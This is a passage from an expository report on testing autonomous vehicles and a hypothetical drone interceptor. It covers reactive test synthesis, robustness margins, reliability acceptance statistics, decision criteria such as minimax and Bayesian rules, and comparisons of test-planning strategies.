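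*Synthesis of Static Test Environments for Observing Sequence-like Behaviors in Autonomous Systems* (Badithela and Murray, 2021) uses fixed closures. *Synthesizing Reactive Test Environments for Autonomous Systems*, by Badithela, Graebener and colleagues, gives an example where fixed closures fail. A robot starts in the middle of a corridor and can finish at either end, and the testers want it to pass through two marked cells first. If there is one on each side of the start, no fixed wall works, because the robot can leave by the open end after passing only one marked cell. A reactive test blocks the end the robot is heading for once it has passed the first cell, and keeps the other end open so that it can finish there after passing the second.

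Badithela and colleagues solved this as a Stackelberg game between tester and robot, and demonstrated the resulting tests on a four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. Many of the same researchers later criticised that version because it ran slowly and didn't guarantee that the best solution would achieve the test objective. *Flow-Based Synthesis of Reactive Tests for Discrete Decision-Making Systems with Temporal Logic* (Graebener, Badithela and colleagues, 2024) presents a replacement that gives that guarantee and can also compute the movements of a second robot that does the blocking. If that robot couldn't get into place in time, the program rules out the solution and looks for another. The problem is NP-hard, but the program reliably handles cases with thousands of integer variables, and the code is available as an open-source package called Floras.

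In experiments with two four-legged robots, the course of each test depended on what the robot under test did, but every test brought it to the intended situation, such as running low on fuel or having to cross difficult ground. The experiments show that the strategies can steer a physical robot, but they aren't evidence that the strategies find more faults than a good engineer would. The US Air Force's research office helped fund the work, although none of the experiments involved a weapon.

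### From pass or fail to a margin

A test planned on a graph can include the aircraft crossing during a chase, but the graph does not specify the exact time or height of the crossing. Graebener and colleagues suggest leaving such details to falsification, which searches a simulator for settings that make the system break a requirement.

The search works better with a margin than with a pass or fail. Suppose the interceptor must always stay at least 50 metres from the aircraft. If *d*(*t*) is their distance at time *t*, the requirement's robustness is

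$$\rho=\min_t\,\bigl(d(t)-50\bigr).$$

A positive ρ means that the interceptor stayed farther away than required, and a negative ρ means that it came too close. If the aircraft crosses 6 seconds after launch and the closest approach is 62 metres, ρ is 12. Crossing at 8 seconds might give 55 metres and a ρ of 5, which suggests trying a later crossing, and at 10 seconds the closest approach is 47 metres, a violation. If the test recorded only pass or fail, the first two results would be identical and would not show which way to change the crossing time.

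Falsification treats ρ as the tester's loss in a zero-sum game. Minimising ρ is a best response when the software is fixed. If the opponent can react during the raid, the tester has to minimise ρ over strategies, as the learned opponents did in the search for a worst case.

When a test covers several requirements, the payoff is usually the smallest of their margins, so the choice of units affects the search. Suppose the interceptor must also break off within 3 seconds. If it comes no closer than 62 metres and breaks off after 1 second, the margins are 12 metres and 2 seconds, and the search will concentrate on time. If distance is measured in kilometres, its margin is 0.012, and the search will concentrate on distance. Testers should first divide each margin by the smallest difference that matters in practice.

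A test can also be too hard to be informative. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If another car cuts in 15 metres ahead and stops instantly, and there is no room to swerve, no autopilot could pass. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) write in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that most methods for generating critical tests ignore such limits and so reject vehicles unjustifiably. In game terms, a fair test leaves the system at least one winning reply. *Barrier-Based Test Synthesis for Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Timed Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2023) addresses both fairness and difficulty for systems that must reach one place by a deadline while avoiding others. Its method picks each test by solving a minimax problem over a fixed number of steps ahead, and the paper proves that the tests are feasible and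 as difficult as possible by its own measure.

### Opponents with adjustable aggressiveness

A tester may want to know how performance falls as the opponent becomes more determined, which a single hardest-possible test can't show. *Generating Test Cases for Autonomous Vehicles With Controllable Levels of Difficulty* (Wang, Ma and Lai, 2026) describes a simulated driver with one adjustable setting. An autonomous car tries to change lanes, and the simulated driver, behind it in the other lane, tries to stop it. The autonomous car moves first, as a Stackelberg leader. The rear car responds by simulating each available acceleration one step ahead and choosing the one with the highest payoff.

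The rear car gains from blocking and delay, and gets a large penalty for a crash. Its aggressiveness, from 0 to 50, sets how much it gains from blocking. One version of the driver accelerates harder as the setting rises. The other starts blocking from further away, at a nominal 20 metres plus the setting (20 to 70 metres).

Wang, Ma and Lai ran 100 simulations of both versions at each of 11 aggressiveness settings. As aggressiveness rose, the autonomous car completed fewer lane changes, and those it completed took longer. All the failures were timeouts, because the car was cautious enough never to crash. The rear car's payoff also rose, but that is weak evidence, since the formula gives a higher payoff for the same blocking at a higher setting. Every run began from the same positions, with the autonomous car travelling at only 30 kilometres an hour in a highway scenario, so it isn't clear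 how well the setting would control difficulty in other traffic.

For the interceptor, the setting could be how soon a target drone starts to dodge. Testing only the most aggressive setting would save flights, but it works only if a weapon that passes there also passes at every easier setting. Li, Sifakis and colleagues call this property rationality, and most of the eight open autopilots they tested lacked it or a second property, determinacy. An autopilot with determinacy that passes a manoeuvre from its start also passes when it starts from any state along the way. Software that lacks rationality can pass at setting 40 and fail at 20, so the flights need to cover the whole range.

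### When the graph is too large

Working backwards takes time proportional to the number of moves in the graph, so it becomes slow as the graph grows. Suppose the planner divides the airspace into 100 × 100 × 10 = 100,000 cells. One interceptor and one target then have 10 billion pairs of positions. Ten battery levels and three possible numbers of remaining interceptors raise this to 300 billion states, which take 300 gigabytes to store at one byte each. A second target multiplies that by 100,000. Planners can merge states, with the risks that abstraction brings, or avoid computing the whole strategy in advance.

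An on-line tester chooses each move during the trial and considers only what can follow from the current state. Another member of the UPPAAL family, UPPAAL TRON, tests real-time software this way, picking at random among the moves the specification allows. A receding-horizon planner looks ahead a fixed time, makes the first move of the best plan, and then plans again.

The look-ahead still has to be quick to compute. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Kataria, Yan and Liu, 2026) tested game-playing controllers for cars at a crossing, first in simulation and then on one-tenth-scale vehicles. The controllers look 1.5 seconds ahead in 15 steps. If each of two cars had five possible accelerations at every step, there would be about 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> joint plans. The controllers instead hold each car's acceleration constant for that time, which would leave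 25. In simulation on a laptop, 95 per cent of decisions took less than 6.6 microseconds. But such a planner can't predict that an opponent will brake and then speed up within the 1.5 seconds.

A tester who plans only 1.5 seconds ahead also has no reason to send the aircraft to its waiting point for a launch that may come half a minute later. One remedy is to solve a small graph in advance and use it to score the state at the end of each look-ahead. In the depot's graph, a state from round 1 would score better than one from round 3.

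Kataria and colleagues' results also suggest what to test in weapons that plan this way. When two simulated cars started from rest and each planned as if both would choose at the same time, both gave way, so they avoided a crash but neither took priority. Two interceptors running the same software could likewise each leave a drone to the other. Random starting positions would almost never be symmetrical enough to reveal this, so testers should set up the symmetrical case deliberately. The researchers also tried cars that ignored the other vehicle or braked unexpectedly. Software that predicts how an enemy will respond should also be tested against targets that don't respond as predicted.

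### From roads to weapons

Working backwards on a graph, measuring margins and checking that a test is fair don't depend on what the vehicle is for. Testers of an interceptor have an advantage over testers of a car, because they can lead the interceptor where they want by moving the target it follows. A car has its own destination, so testers can only block its way.

Opponents in driving tests have different motives from a weapon's enemies. The rear car in Wang, Ma and Lai's game avoids crashes, but an attack drone may be trying to hit the launcher, so its payoff for a collision needs the opposite sign. Li, Sifakis and colleagues restrict their analysis to conditions in which other road users obey the rules and nobody attacks the vehicle. A weapon has to work without either assumption. Driving testers can delete unwinnable tests as unfair, but an enemy may choose exactly those situations,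 so weapons testers should keep every practicable one and record the failure as a limit of the weapon instead of a fault in its software.

Repeating a flight trial also costs more than rerunning a program. A software tester can restart a program thousands of times, and the input-fair rule relies on such repetition. If the interceptor's chase outlasts the aircraft's approach only one time in four, observing the crossing once takes four flights on average, so 40 flights yield about ten observations. Range safety staff may also have to clear every path the trial could take, which limits how much the trial can branch.

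Finally, a reactive test steers the weapon into one situation. If the interceptor breaks off correctly in 36 of 40 forced crossings, the testers can estimate its success rate during a crossing at 90 per cent, but they cannot pool those flights with the others, just as they could not pool the high and low approaches.

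## Deciding whether to accept the weapon after testing

After the test flights, the army must choose whether to field the interceptor, reject it, or field it with restrictions. An acceptance rule states in advance which results lead to which decision. To write one, the army has to decide how serious each kind of mistake would be.

### Producer's and consumer's risk

Suppose the army requires the interceptor to be 90 per cent reliable, meaning that the launcher, the drone and the software all work in at least nine raids out of ten. This figure is separate from the interception rates in the depot's table, because an interceptor can work properly and still miss. The enemy's tactics also affect reliability, since a saturation raid might crash software that works well against a single attacking drone.

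Producer's risk is the chance that testers fail a good weapon, and consumer's risk is the chance that they pass a bad one. The names come from factory inspection and fit weapons poorly. The US National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) points out that manufacturers bear most of the risk of unreliable commercial products, while the government and the troops bear most of it for weapons. Troops also lose when testers fail a good weapon, because they go without it.

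A weapon with true reliability *r* completes *n* flights without a malfunction with probability *r<sup>n</sup>*. A weapon that just meets a 90 per cent reliability requirement has a 0.9<sup>16</sup> = 0.185 chance of completing 16 flights without a malfunction, and a less reliable weapon has a smaller chance. Testers therefore say that 16 successes without failure support 90 per cent reliability at 80 per cent confidence. Fifteen successes without failure support it at only 79 per cent confidence.

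| Flights | Failures allowed | Chance that a 90% weapon passes | Chance that a 95% weapon fails | Chance that a 98% weapon fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 19% | 56% | 28% |
| 29 | 1 | 20% | 43% | 11% |
| 42 | 2 | 20% | 35% | 5% |

All three tests limit consumer's risk to about 20 per cent, but the short one fails more than half of weapons that exceed the requirement by five points. Testers can see this before flying by plotting an operating characteristic curve, which shows the chance of passing at each level of true reliability. *Reliability Test Planning Guidance*, from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), plots these curves for tests that allow zero to five failures.

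Testers also choose who bears the burden of proof. In acceptance testing, the weapon fails unless the flights show that it meets the requirement, while in rejection testing it passes unless they show that it doesn't. With 16 flights and 80 per cent confidence, one failed flight is enough to fail a weapon in acceptance testing, but it takes four in rejection testing. A weapon that succeeds on 80 per cent of flights has a 3 per cent chance of passing acceptance testing and a 60 per cent chance of passing rejection testing. A report that the interceptor "passed at 80 per cent confidence" could refer to either test, and DOT&E (2013) included a tutorial on the distinction in its training material.

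In *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), a National Research Council panel of statisticians suggested a more balanced approach. The buyer sets one level of performance below which the weapon is deficient and a higher one above which it is satisfactory, and is content with either decision in between. For example, leaving other considerations aside for now, an interceptor that succeeds 80 per cent of the time could count as deficient and one that succeeds 95 per cent of the time as satisfactory.

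### One table of losses, three decisions

Suppose the army can estimate the total loss from each decision over the weapon's life, counting money, damage to the depot and harm to others. If it rejects the interceptor, the garrison keeps using its guns and loses 60 units whether or not the weapon was good. Under limited fielding, the software may launch only after a soldier approves, which wastes some of a good weapon's speed but lets soldiers catch many of a bad weapon's mistakes.

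| Decision | Loss if good | Loss if bad | Worst loss | Regret if good | Regret if bad | Worst regret | Average loss if "good" has probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 20 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 30 | 30 | **41** |
| Reject | 60 | 60 | **60** | 40 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Limited fielding | 38 | 66 | 66 | 18 | 6 | **18** | 46.4 |

Write *L*(*a*, *s*) for the loss from decision *a* when the true state of the weapon is *s*, and *P*(*s*) for the probability of that state. Three criteria then pick *a* to minimise, respectively,

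$$\max_s L(a,s), \qquad \sum_s P(s)\,L(a,s), \qquad \max_s\Bigl[L(a,s)-\min_{b}L(b,s)\Bigr].$$

Abraham Wald, who developed the general theory of statistical decisions in the 1940s, treated a decision as a game against nature and used the criterion on the left, minimax loss. Under this criterion, the army rejects the interceptor. A Bayesian uses the middle expression, the average loss, and fields the weapon at a probability of 0.7. The expression on the right is minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 while discussing Wald's work. Regret is the loss from a decision minus the loss from the best decision for the true state. Minimising the largest regret leads to limited fielding.

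A Bayesian who thinks the weapon is good with probability *p* expects a loss of 90 − 70*p* from fielding, 66 − 28*p* from limited fielding and 60 from rejection. Rejection and limited fielding have equal expected losses at *p* = 6/28 = 0.214, and limited fielding and fielding at *p* = 24/42 = 0.571, so the Bayesian rejects the weapon below 0.214, fields it above 0.571 and chooses limited fielding in between. Publishing these two thresholds with the decision is more useful than publishing the decision alone, because an official who doubts the figure of 0.7 can see how wrong it would have to be to change the decision.

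### What the flights change

A good interceptor has a 44 per cent chance of completing 16 flights without failure, and a bad one has a 2.8 per cent chance. Completing all 16 therefore multiplies the odds that the interceptor is good by the ratio of these chances, 15.6. If the probability that it is good was 0.7 before testing, the odds rise from 2.33 to 36.5, which is a probability of 0.97. Each failure in place of a success cuts the odds to about a fifth.

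| Failures in 16 flights | Probability that the weapon is good | Bayesian | Minimax regret | Minimax loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | field | field | reject |
| 1 | 0.88 | field | field | reject |
| 2 | 0.62 | field | limited fielding | reject |
| 3 | 0.25 | limited fielding | reject | reject |
| 4 or more | 0.07 or less | reject | reject | reject |

The best rule that doesn't use random draws is in the regret column. Its worst expected regret is 5.5, compared with 18 when the army decides without any test flights.

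Under minimax loss, the best rule is to reject the interceptor whatever the test flights show. Always rejecting it keeps the loss at 60. Any rule that sometimes fields it, even with limits, will sometimes field a bad one, so the rule's average loss with a bad weapon is more than 60. This holds even for a thousand flights, so an army that followed this criterion with this table would have no reason to test.

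The table of losses also helps to set the number of flights. The panel recommended continuing to test only while the next trial reduces the expected loss from a wrong decision by at least the cost of the trial. Starting from 0.7, the Bayesian's expected loss is 41 without testing, 36.3 with 16 flights and 34.3 with 32. Knowing the truth would reduce it only to 32. If a flight costs 0.2 units, each batch of 16 costs 3.2, so the first batch is worth flying because it reduces the expected loss by 4.7, but the second isn't because it reduces the loss by only 2.0.

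The panel admitted that these losses are hard to estimate and that someone may have to weigh soldiers' lives against the cost of testing. It added that good procedures are fairly insensitive to the exact figures. In this example, raising the loss for fielding a bad weapon from 90 to 100 changes the Bayesian's decision only when the test produces exactly two failures.

### Three tactics and 40 flights

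An interceptor that is reliable against a lone drone may not be reliable against a saturation raid, so each of the three tactics needs its own test flights. Sixteen clean flights per tactic would take 48 flights, and the testers have 40. Thirteen clean flights per tactic would support 88 per cent reliability at the same confidence, only two points lower. Producer's risk, the chance of rejecting a good weapon, is a bigger problem. A weapon that is 98 per cent reliable has a 72 per cent chance of completing 16 flights without a failure, but only a 38 per cent chance of completing all 48.

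Pooling the tactics needs far fewer flights but can hide a weakness. Suppose the interceptor works in 13 of 13 direct attacks, 13 of 13 decoy raids and 10 of 14 saturation raids. Its overall success rate is 90 per cent (36 of 40), so a report that gave only the average would show that it met its requirement. The panel gave a similar warning about a missile whose average hit rate of 0.80 came from perfect results in three scenarios and 0.20 in the fourth.

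A hierarchical Bayesian model is a compromise between pooling the tactics and treating them separately. It assumes that the three reliabilities are related but not equal, so each estimate moves partway towards the overall rate. In a simplified version, the tester adds *κ* imaginary flights at the overall rate of 0.9 to each tactic's record. The estimate for saturation is then (10 + 0.9*κ*)/(14 + *κ*).

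| How alike the tactics are | Imaginary flights | Estimate for saturation | Estimate for direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Somewhat alike | 10 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Very alike | 100 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Identical (pooled) | no limit | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A full hierarchical model also estimates from the data how similar the tactics are, but three tactics are too few to estimate this well, so the result depends mostly on what the analyst assumed beforehand. The probability that the interceptor meets the requirement against saturation is 7 per cent with ten imaginary flights and 24 per cent with 100.

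The panel recommended such models for getting more out of small samples, provided that analysts check the assumptions. When there is an enemy, analysts need to check that the tactics resemble one another. The lowest of several rates is often low partly through bad luck, and moving it towards the average corrects for this. But an enemy looks for the tactic that is unlike the others, and for that tactic the correction moves the estimate in the wrong direction.

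The testers could instead use all 40 flights on saturation, the tactic they expect to be worst. If they allow one failure, a weapon that is 98 per cent reliable against it passes 81 per cent of the time, and a pass gives 92 per cent confidence that reliability against saturation is at least 90 per cent. The result applies to decoys only if saturation is the hardest case, which nobody knows before flying.

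A mixed plan starts with eight flights against each of the three tactics, 24 in all. An interceptor that is only 80 per cent reliable against one tactic has an 83 per cent chance of failing at least once in its eight flights against it. The testers then fly the remaining 16 against whichever tactic looks worst, and 16 flights there without a failure meet the usual standard. Eight flights without a failure against each of the other two tactics give only 57 per cent confidence, and the testers should report this.

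Testers may leave out a hard condition because it is rare. In a hypothetical example, National Research Council statisticians describe a missile that hits more than 80 per cent of the time in ordinary levels of an obscurant, which hides the target, but only 30 per cent in extreme levels. The operational testers use modest levels because extreme ones seldom occur, and the missile passes. An enemy then develops a stronger obscurant, and commanders wrongly infer from the test result that the missile may cope with it.

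### Is minimax too pessimistic?

Savage objected that minimizing the maximum loss can require a decision-maker to ignore any amount of evidence, as it does here. One reply is that Wald's theory suits losses that are zero when the decision is right, and that minimax loss and minimax regret are the same for such losses. On this view, the problem is a carelessly chosen loss table.

Assuming the worst about the enemy's tactic is reasonable, because the enemy is looking for the most damaging one. But nobody, including a contractor who wants a sale, made the interceptor good or bad in order to hurt the army. It therefore seems better to calculate each loss in the table assuming the enemy responds as damagingly as it can, and then use an average or regret to handle uncertainty about the interceptor's quality.

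### Who chooses the prior?

A Bayesian decision depends on a starting probability, or prior, and the people who supply it may have a stake in the result. If the project office's prior is 0.7 and an auditor's is 0.5, the army fields the interceptor under the first but limits its use under the second. The panel saw the objectivity of ordinary significance tests as an advantage because the parties to a weapons purchase have different incentives.

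Bayesians reply that data soon reduce the influence of the prior. After 16 clean flights, anyone who initially gave the weapon more than an 8 per cent chance of being good would field it. An ordinary pass mark doesn't remove the need for a prior. If only one interceptor in ten is good, a clean run still leaves a 36 per cent chance that the weapon is bad, but the reported confidence figure is the same whatever the proportion of good interceptors. The panel found that analysts and decision-makers often misread a pass as meaning that the weapon probably meets its requirement.

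Robust Bayesian methods use a range of priors instead of one. Suppose everyone accepts that the prior probability lies between 0.4 and 0.8. With no failures or one in 16 flights, every prior in the range leads to fielding, so there is no need to agree on a single prior. With two failures, the final probability ranges from 0.32 to 0.73, and the army has to choose between limited and full fielding. It can fly more trials or choose limited fielding, which has the smallest expected loss under the least favourable prior.

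Another compromise puts a weight ε on the possibility that the prior is worthless. The army then minimises

$$(1-\varepsilon)\times\text{average loss}+\varepsilon\times\text{worst loss}.$$

Before any flights, with a prior of 0.7, the army fields the weapon if ε is below 0.18, limits it if ε is between 0.18 and 0.69, and rejects it if ε is above 0.69. Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed a closely related method in 1952, which chooses the decision with the lowest average loss among those whose worst loss stays under a cap. A cap of 70 rules out full fielding and leads to limited fielding. The cap resembles the floor of 60 per cent that protected the garrison when it was unsure which type of enemy it faced.

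### Regret and the list of options

Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that, under minimax regret, the choice between two options can change when someone adds a third that nobody would choose. Suppose an official adds a plan to equip every depot in the country at once, with a loss of 5 if the weapon is good and 100 if it is bad.

| Decision | Regret if good | Regret if bad | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
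| Equip every depot | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Field | 15 | 30 | **30** |
| Reject | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| Limited fielding | 33 | 6 | 33 |

The army doesn't choose the rash plan, but including it on the list changes the choice from limited to full fielding. An official who wanted full fielding could include such a plan to get that result. Minimax loss and a Bayesian average don't have this weakness, because each option's score depends only on its own losses.

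Charles Manski, an economist who has done much to revive minimax regret, answers that a decision-maker faces one actual list of options, and that doing well on that list matters more than being consistent across hypothetical ones. This is persuasive if someone neutral draws up the list. In a weapons programme, the safest course is to fix the options before testing and include only those the army could afford and would consider.

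Manski argues for regret because it keeps the decision close to the best one available, whatever the truth is. It needs no prior and, unlike minimax loss, takes the evidence into account. He and Aleksey Tetenov have also proposed choosing the size of a medical trial by the worst expected regret that could remain after it, instead of by conventional error rates.

Manski has also pointed out that minimising the worst-case regret often means splitting a population between treatments when nobody knows which is better. If the army has seven depots, it can field the interceptor fully at two and with limits at five. The worst average regret per depot is then 12.9, against 18 for limited fielding everywhere. The true figure could be higher because the enemy, unlike a disease, can choose to attack whichever depots turn out to be weaker.

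### Results that an opponent has shaped

The results discussed so far have depended only on the weapon and on luck. The Pentagon plans to use exercises and combat performance to help decide which autonomous weapons to expand, and an enemy can influence those data.

Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019), in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, analyse a game in which a defender sees *n* observations and must decide whether an attacker produced them. Without an attacker, the data follow a known distribution *p*. An attacker picks another distribution *q* from a permitted set, at a cost *c*(*q*). The attacker's payoff is the chance of escaping detection minus this cost. The defender tries to minimise the chance of a missed attack plus a constant times the chance of a false alarm.

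Testers at the depot might record whether the radar showed a false echo on each combat flight, to help them decide whether to count these flights as evidence about the weapon. Suppose half of all flights would show a false echo without any spoofing, and an enemy can raise that proportion by spoofing the radar. Heavier spoofing does more damage but is easier to notice.

Yasodharan and Loiseau prove that the game has an equilibrium, usually in mixed strategies, in which the defender uses a likelihood ratio test. The defender calculates how many times more probable the data are under an attack than without one, much as 16 clean flights were 15.6 times as likely from a good interceptor, and raises the alarm if this ratio exceeds a threshold. As *n* grows, the attacker's choice approaches the distribution that takes the least effort, and the defender's error shrinks exponentially at the same rate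 as in an ordinary test of *p* against that distribution.

The result depends on two assumptions. One of the attacker's distributions must have a lower cost than all the others, and the undisturbed distribution must be far enough from every distribution the attacker can choose. In a simulation that meets the second condition, with a natural rate of 0.5 and a lowest-cost attack of 0.8, the error shrinks roughly as *e*<sup>−0.054*n*</sup>, as the theory predicts. In another simulation, which does not meet it, the attacker may choose any rate from 0.6 to 0.9, and 0.9 has the lowest cost. The theory would give *e*<sup>−0.111*n*</sup>, but the simulated error shrinks only at about *e*<sup>−0.032*n*</sup>, because the attacker does better with a higher-cost attack that is harder to detect.

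A tester who relied on the formula in the second case would expect every 21 additional flights to cut the error to a tenth, when it takes about 72. The simulations also use up to 400 observations, so they provide little evidence about tests with only 40.

The model requires one attack to cost less than all the others, so it does not cover minimax testing, in which every attack costs the same and the defender has to plan against whichever is hardest to detect. A defender who knows the costs can do better than minimax, as the garrison did, but faces the same danger if the costs are wrong. Yasodharan and Loiseau fix the number of observations in advance and leave open what happens if the defender can stop early.

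The organisation running the test can also shape its results. Gaier and Marshall (1999), in *Strategic Information Generation and Transmission*, model a military service that designs a test and reports the results to officials who decide whether to buy the weapon. They show that overseeing the test's design always leaves the officials better off, while overseeing only the report may not. A service that must report every result can still choose test flights that reveal little.

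Navy testers changed the acceptance rule for the Airborne Self-Protection Jammer after trials had begun, deciding that certain failures of its self-diagnostic software did not count. The jammer passed, but it would have failed if they had counted those failures. The interceptor's test plan should therefore define what counts as a malfunction and how many are allowed, and an outside office should approve both before the first flight.

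### American advice and practice

The 1998 panel found that operational testers mostly compared averages with requirements, sometimes adding a significance test. They commonly accepted a 20 per cent chance of each kind of error because they couldn't afford more trials, and rarely weighed one error against the other. The panel wanted reports to include a table of error rates for different test sizes, separate estimates and ranges for each scenario, and an explicit comparison of the consequences of passing and failing the weapon.

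Testers found statistics expensive because statistical tests can require many trials. To detect an improvement in hit probability from 50 to 60 per cent, with a 10 per cent risk of seeing an improvement that isn't there and a 10 per cent risk of missing a real one, the planners of the Longbow Apache helicopter's trials needed about 325 firing opportunities for the new helicopter and as many for the old. National Research Council statisticians also calculated that, with 50 trials, a system needs a true reliability of 88.5 per cent to have a 79 per cent chance of demonstrating 81 per cent reliability at 80 per cent confidence. They suggested sequential tests, which stop as soon as the answer is clear. If testers stop the 16-flight test at the first failure, an interceptor that succeeds 80 per cent of the time uses about five flights on average. Stopping early is harder in operational tests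 because ranges and troops are scheduled in advance.

The panel also doubted that testing works as a final exam, since the department almost never cancels a system because of its test results. It wanted testers to look for faults throughout development, while engineers could still fix them cheaply. A decision rule that allows only "accept" or "reject" therefore leaves out the usual outcome, which is to repair the weapon and test it again.

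Some later guidance follows this advice. DOT&E allows Bayesian assurance testing, which uses earlier evidence to shorten an operational test. Suppose the interceptor has flown ten clean developmental flights against each tactic, and the testers count them at half weight. Starting from a prior that treats every reliability as equally likely, they then need ten more clean flights per tactic, or 30 in total instead of 48, for an 80 per cent probability that the interceptor meets the requirement. If the developmental flights provide no information about real use, the probability is only 69 per cent. The 1998 panel warned that adding developmental and operational data together often gives badly biased estimates, because different things go wrong in the two kinds of test.

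Progress has been uneven. In a briefing on reliability testing, Schmieder blames the 2002 cancellation of a military handbook for a loss of rigour, especially over producer's risk. The Navy's operational test force (COMOPTEVFOR) now gives its staff the *OT Statistical Design and Analysis Handbook* (2020), a quick reference to the statistical methods it uses most. Testers may not follow such handbooks when money and time run short.

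In *Trustworthy Autonomy* (2020), Porter, McAnally and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, recommend a form of limited fielding for autonomous weapons that also collects evidence. They compare the method to training junior doctors. Testers first certify the least risky ability for use under supervision. Meanwhile, the system records what it would have done with its riskier abilities, and it is given more freedom as that record improves. The interceptor would launch only with a soldier's approval, while its software logged the launches it would have made alone.

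The table of losses treated limited fielding as permanent. Suppose instead that it lasts for a tenth of the weapon's life and then reveals whether the interceptor is good. The loss is 0.1 × 38 + 0.9 × 20 = 21.8 for a good weapon and 0.1 × 66 + 0.9 × 60 = 60.6 for a bad one. The Bayesian with a prior of 0.7 now expects to lose 33.4, less than the 41 from fielding at once, and limited fielding's worst regret drops from 18 to 1.8.

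The gain from limited fielding depends on the record being informative, but an enemy that can saturate the defence may hold back until the garrison trusts the software. Limited fielding also gives the enemy time to study the weapon. Porter and colleagues want testers to compare how quickly adversaries can find ways to exploit a system with how quickly its developers can respond. If the enemy needs two months to find a new trick and the contractor needs six to fix it, a good record over the past year is weak evidence of how the weapon will perform over the next.

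## Judging whether a game-based plan beats an ordinary one

A game-based plan costs more to prepare than an ordinary one because somebody has to describe the enemy, build a simulator and search it for damaging tactics. The same money could pay for more flights, so a fair comparison must give every plan the same total budget. To be informative, the comparison must also score the plans against some opponents that the game's planner never considered.

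### Four planners with 40 flights each

Suppose a raid on the depot has four features with three settings each: size (one, four or ten drones), height (low, medium or high), decoys (none, a few or many) and jamming (none, light or heavy). That makes 81 possible raids. Four planners each get 40 flights.

1. The random planner draws 40 different raids by lot.
2. The factorial planner uses only the lowest and highest setting of each feature, which gives 16 raids, and flies each one two or three times to measure how much each feature matters.
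3. The combinatorial planner borrows a method from software testing, where some faults appear only when several settings coincide. Twenty-seven well-chosen raids include every possible combination of three settings. The planner flies those and draws 13 others by lot.
4. The game-based planner believes that the enemy has no heavy jammers. A search on a simulator picks out four kinds of raid as the most damaging, and each kind gets ten flights.

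Someone else has secretly put two flaws into the software. The first can appear when ten drones fly in low behind many decoys, which is one of the four kinds of attack in the game-based plan. The second can appear when four drones fly at medium height under heavy jamming.

| Plan | First flaw, if it shows every time | First flaw, if it shows 30% of the time | Second flaw, every time | Second flaw, 30% of the time |
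|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88% | 38% | 88% | 38% |
| Factorial | 100% | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| Combinatorial | 100% | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| Game-based | 100% | 97% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage is the chance that a plan exposes the flaw at least once. The game-based plan does best on the first flaw, but its advantage over the random and combinatorial plans is large only if the flaw is intermittent, because catching an intermittent flaw takes repeated flights. The game-based plan cannot find the second flaw because its planner ruled out heavy jamming. The factorial plan also misses the second flaw because it never flies a middle setting.

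A compromise is to fly the 27 combinatorial raids and then three more of each kind that the game picked, which leaves one flight over. If both flaws are intermittent, this plan finds the first 76 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent of the time. If the flaws always show, it is certain to find both.

So far both planners have had the same number of flights, but the game-based planner has also spent money on describing the enemy and running the search. If this modelling costs as much as 20 flights, the game-based planner should get only 20, or five for each kind of raid. The chance of finding the intermittent first flaw then falls to 83 per cent, the same as for the factorial plan. If the modelling costs more, the factorial plan is better even at finding the flaw that the game-based planner expected. The game-based plan compares better if later versions of the weapon can reuse the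 simulator.

### Choosing the opponents who keep score

The result depends heavily on who chooses the hidden flaws. If the game's planner chooses them, or if the opponents used for scoring come from the planner's own description of the enemy, the comparison will leave out flaws the planner didn't anticipate, and the game-based plan will win easily. A separate team should therefore choose the flaws and opponents without seeing any of the plans. It should also score the plans in flight or on a different simulator from the one the planner searched, because a search that exploits a simulator's error will look just as successful when the same simulator checks it.

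Counting the flaws each plan finds isn't enough, because an enemy needs only one that remains. To score the plans better, engineers repair whatever each plan exposed, which produces four versions of the software. The separate team then attacks each version with the same number of simulated raids and the same computing time, and records the lowest interception rate that holds up in fresh raids. In the example, the versions repaired after the factorial and game-based plans would still contain the second flaw, and a competent team would probably find it.

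One comparison on one weapon proves very little. If one plan finds 60 per cent of hidden flaws and another finds 40 per cent, it takes about 100 flaws per plan to detect the difference reliably. At 40 flights per flaw, the two plans would need 8,000 flights, so nearly all of the comparison has to happen in simulation. Kukreja and colleagues did not make such a comparison in their work on regression tests, and gave a worked example instead of running trials on real software.

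### What patrol schedulers have shown

The best field evidence on security games comes from patrols. An and Tambe, whose research group built most of the systems, described them in 2012. Ranger patrols against poachers came later.

| User | What the program schedules or predicts | Evidence | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles airport police, from 2007 | road checkpoints and dog patrols | the police kept using it | attacks are too rare to count |
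| US Federal Air Marshals Service, from 2009 | marshals on international flights | the service kept using it | attacks are too rare to count |
| US Coast Guard in Boston, from 2011 | boat patrols | comparison with schedules made by people, and a team of mock attackers | nobody knows whether real attackers would agree |
| Los Angeles Metro | ticket inspections | revenue recovered | revenue also changes for other reasons |
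| Wildlife rangers in Uganda and Cambodia | where poachers will set snares | snares found on patrol | a good prediction may not need a game |

Continued use shows that the schedules were practical, which was hard to achieve. The air marshals' program has to cover thousands of flights a day and leave the marshals time to board, fly and get off. But continued use is weak evidence that the schedules improve safety, because several years without an attack can be almost as likely if they have no effect. Suppose an airport would suffer one attack every 20 years on average without a program, and the program halves that risk. The chance of five years without an attack is then 78 per cent without the program and 88 per cent with it.

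PROTECT, the Coast Guard's patrol-scheduling program, was the first of these systems to be evaluated with data from real operations. The evaluators compared its schedules with ones people had made, and its developers reported that mock attackers judged the patrols a stronger deterrent after the Coast Guard adopted the program than before. This is better evidence than an agency's continued use of a program, although a before-and-after comparison can't separate the program's effect from the effects of other changes in the port.

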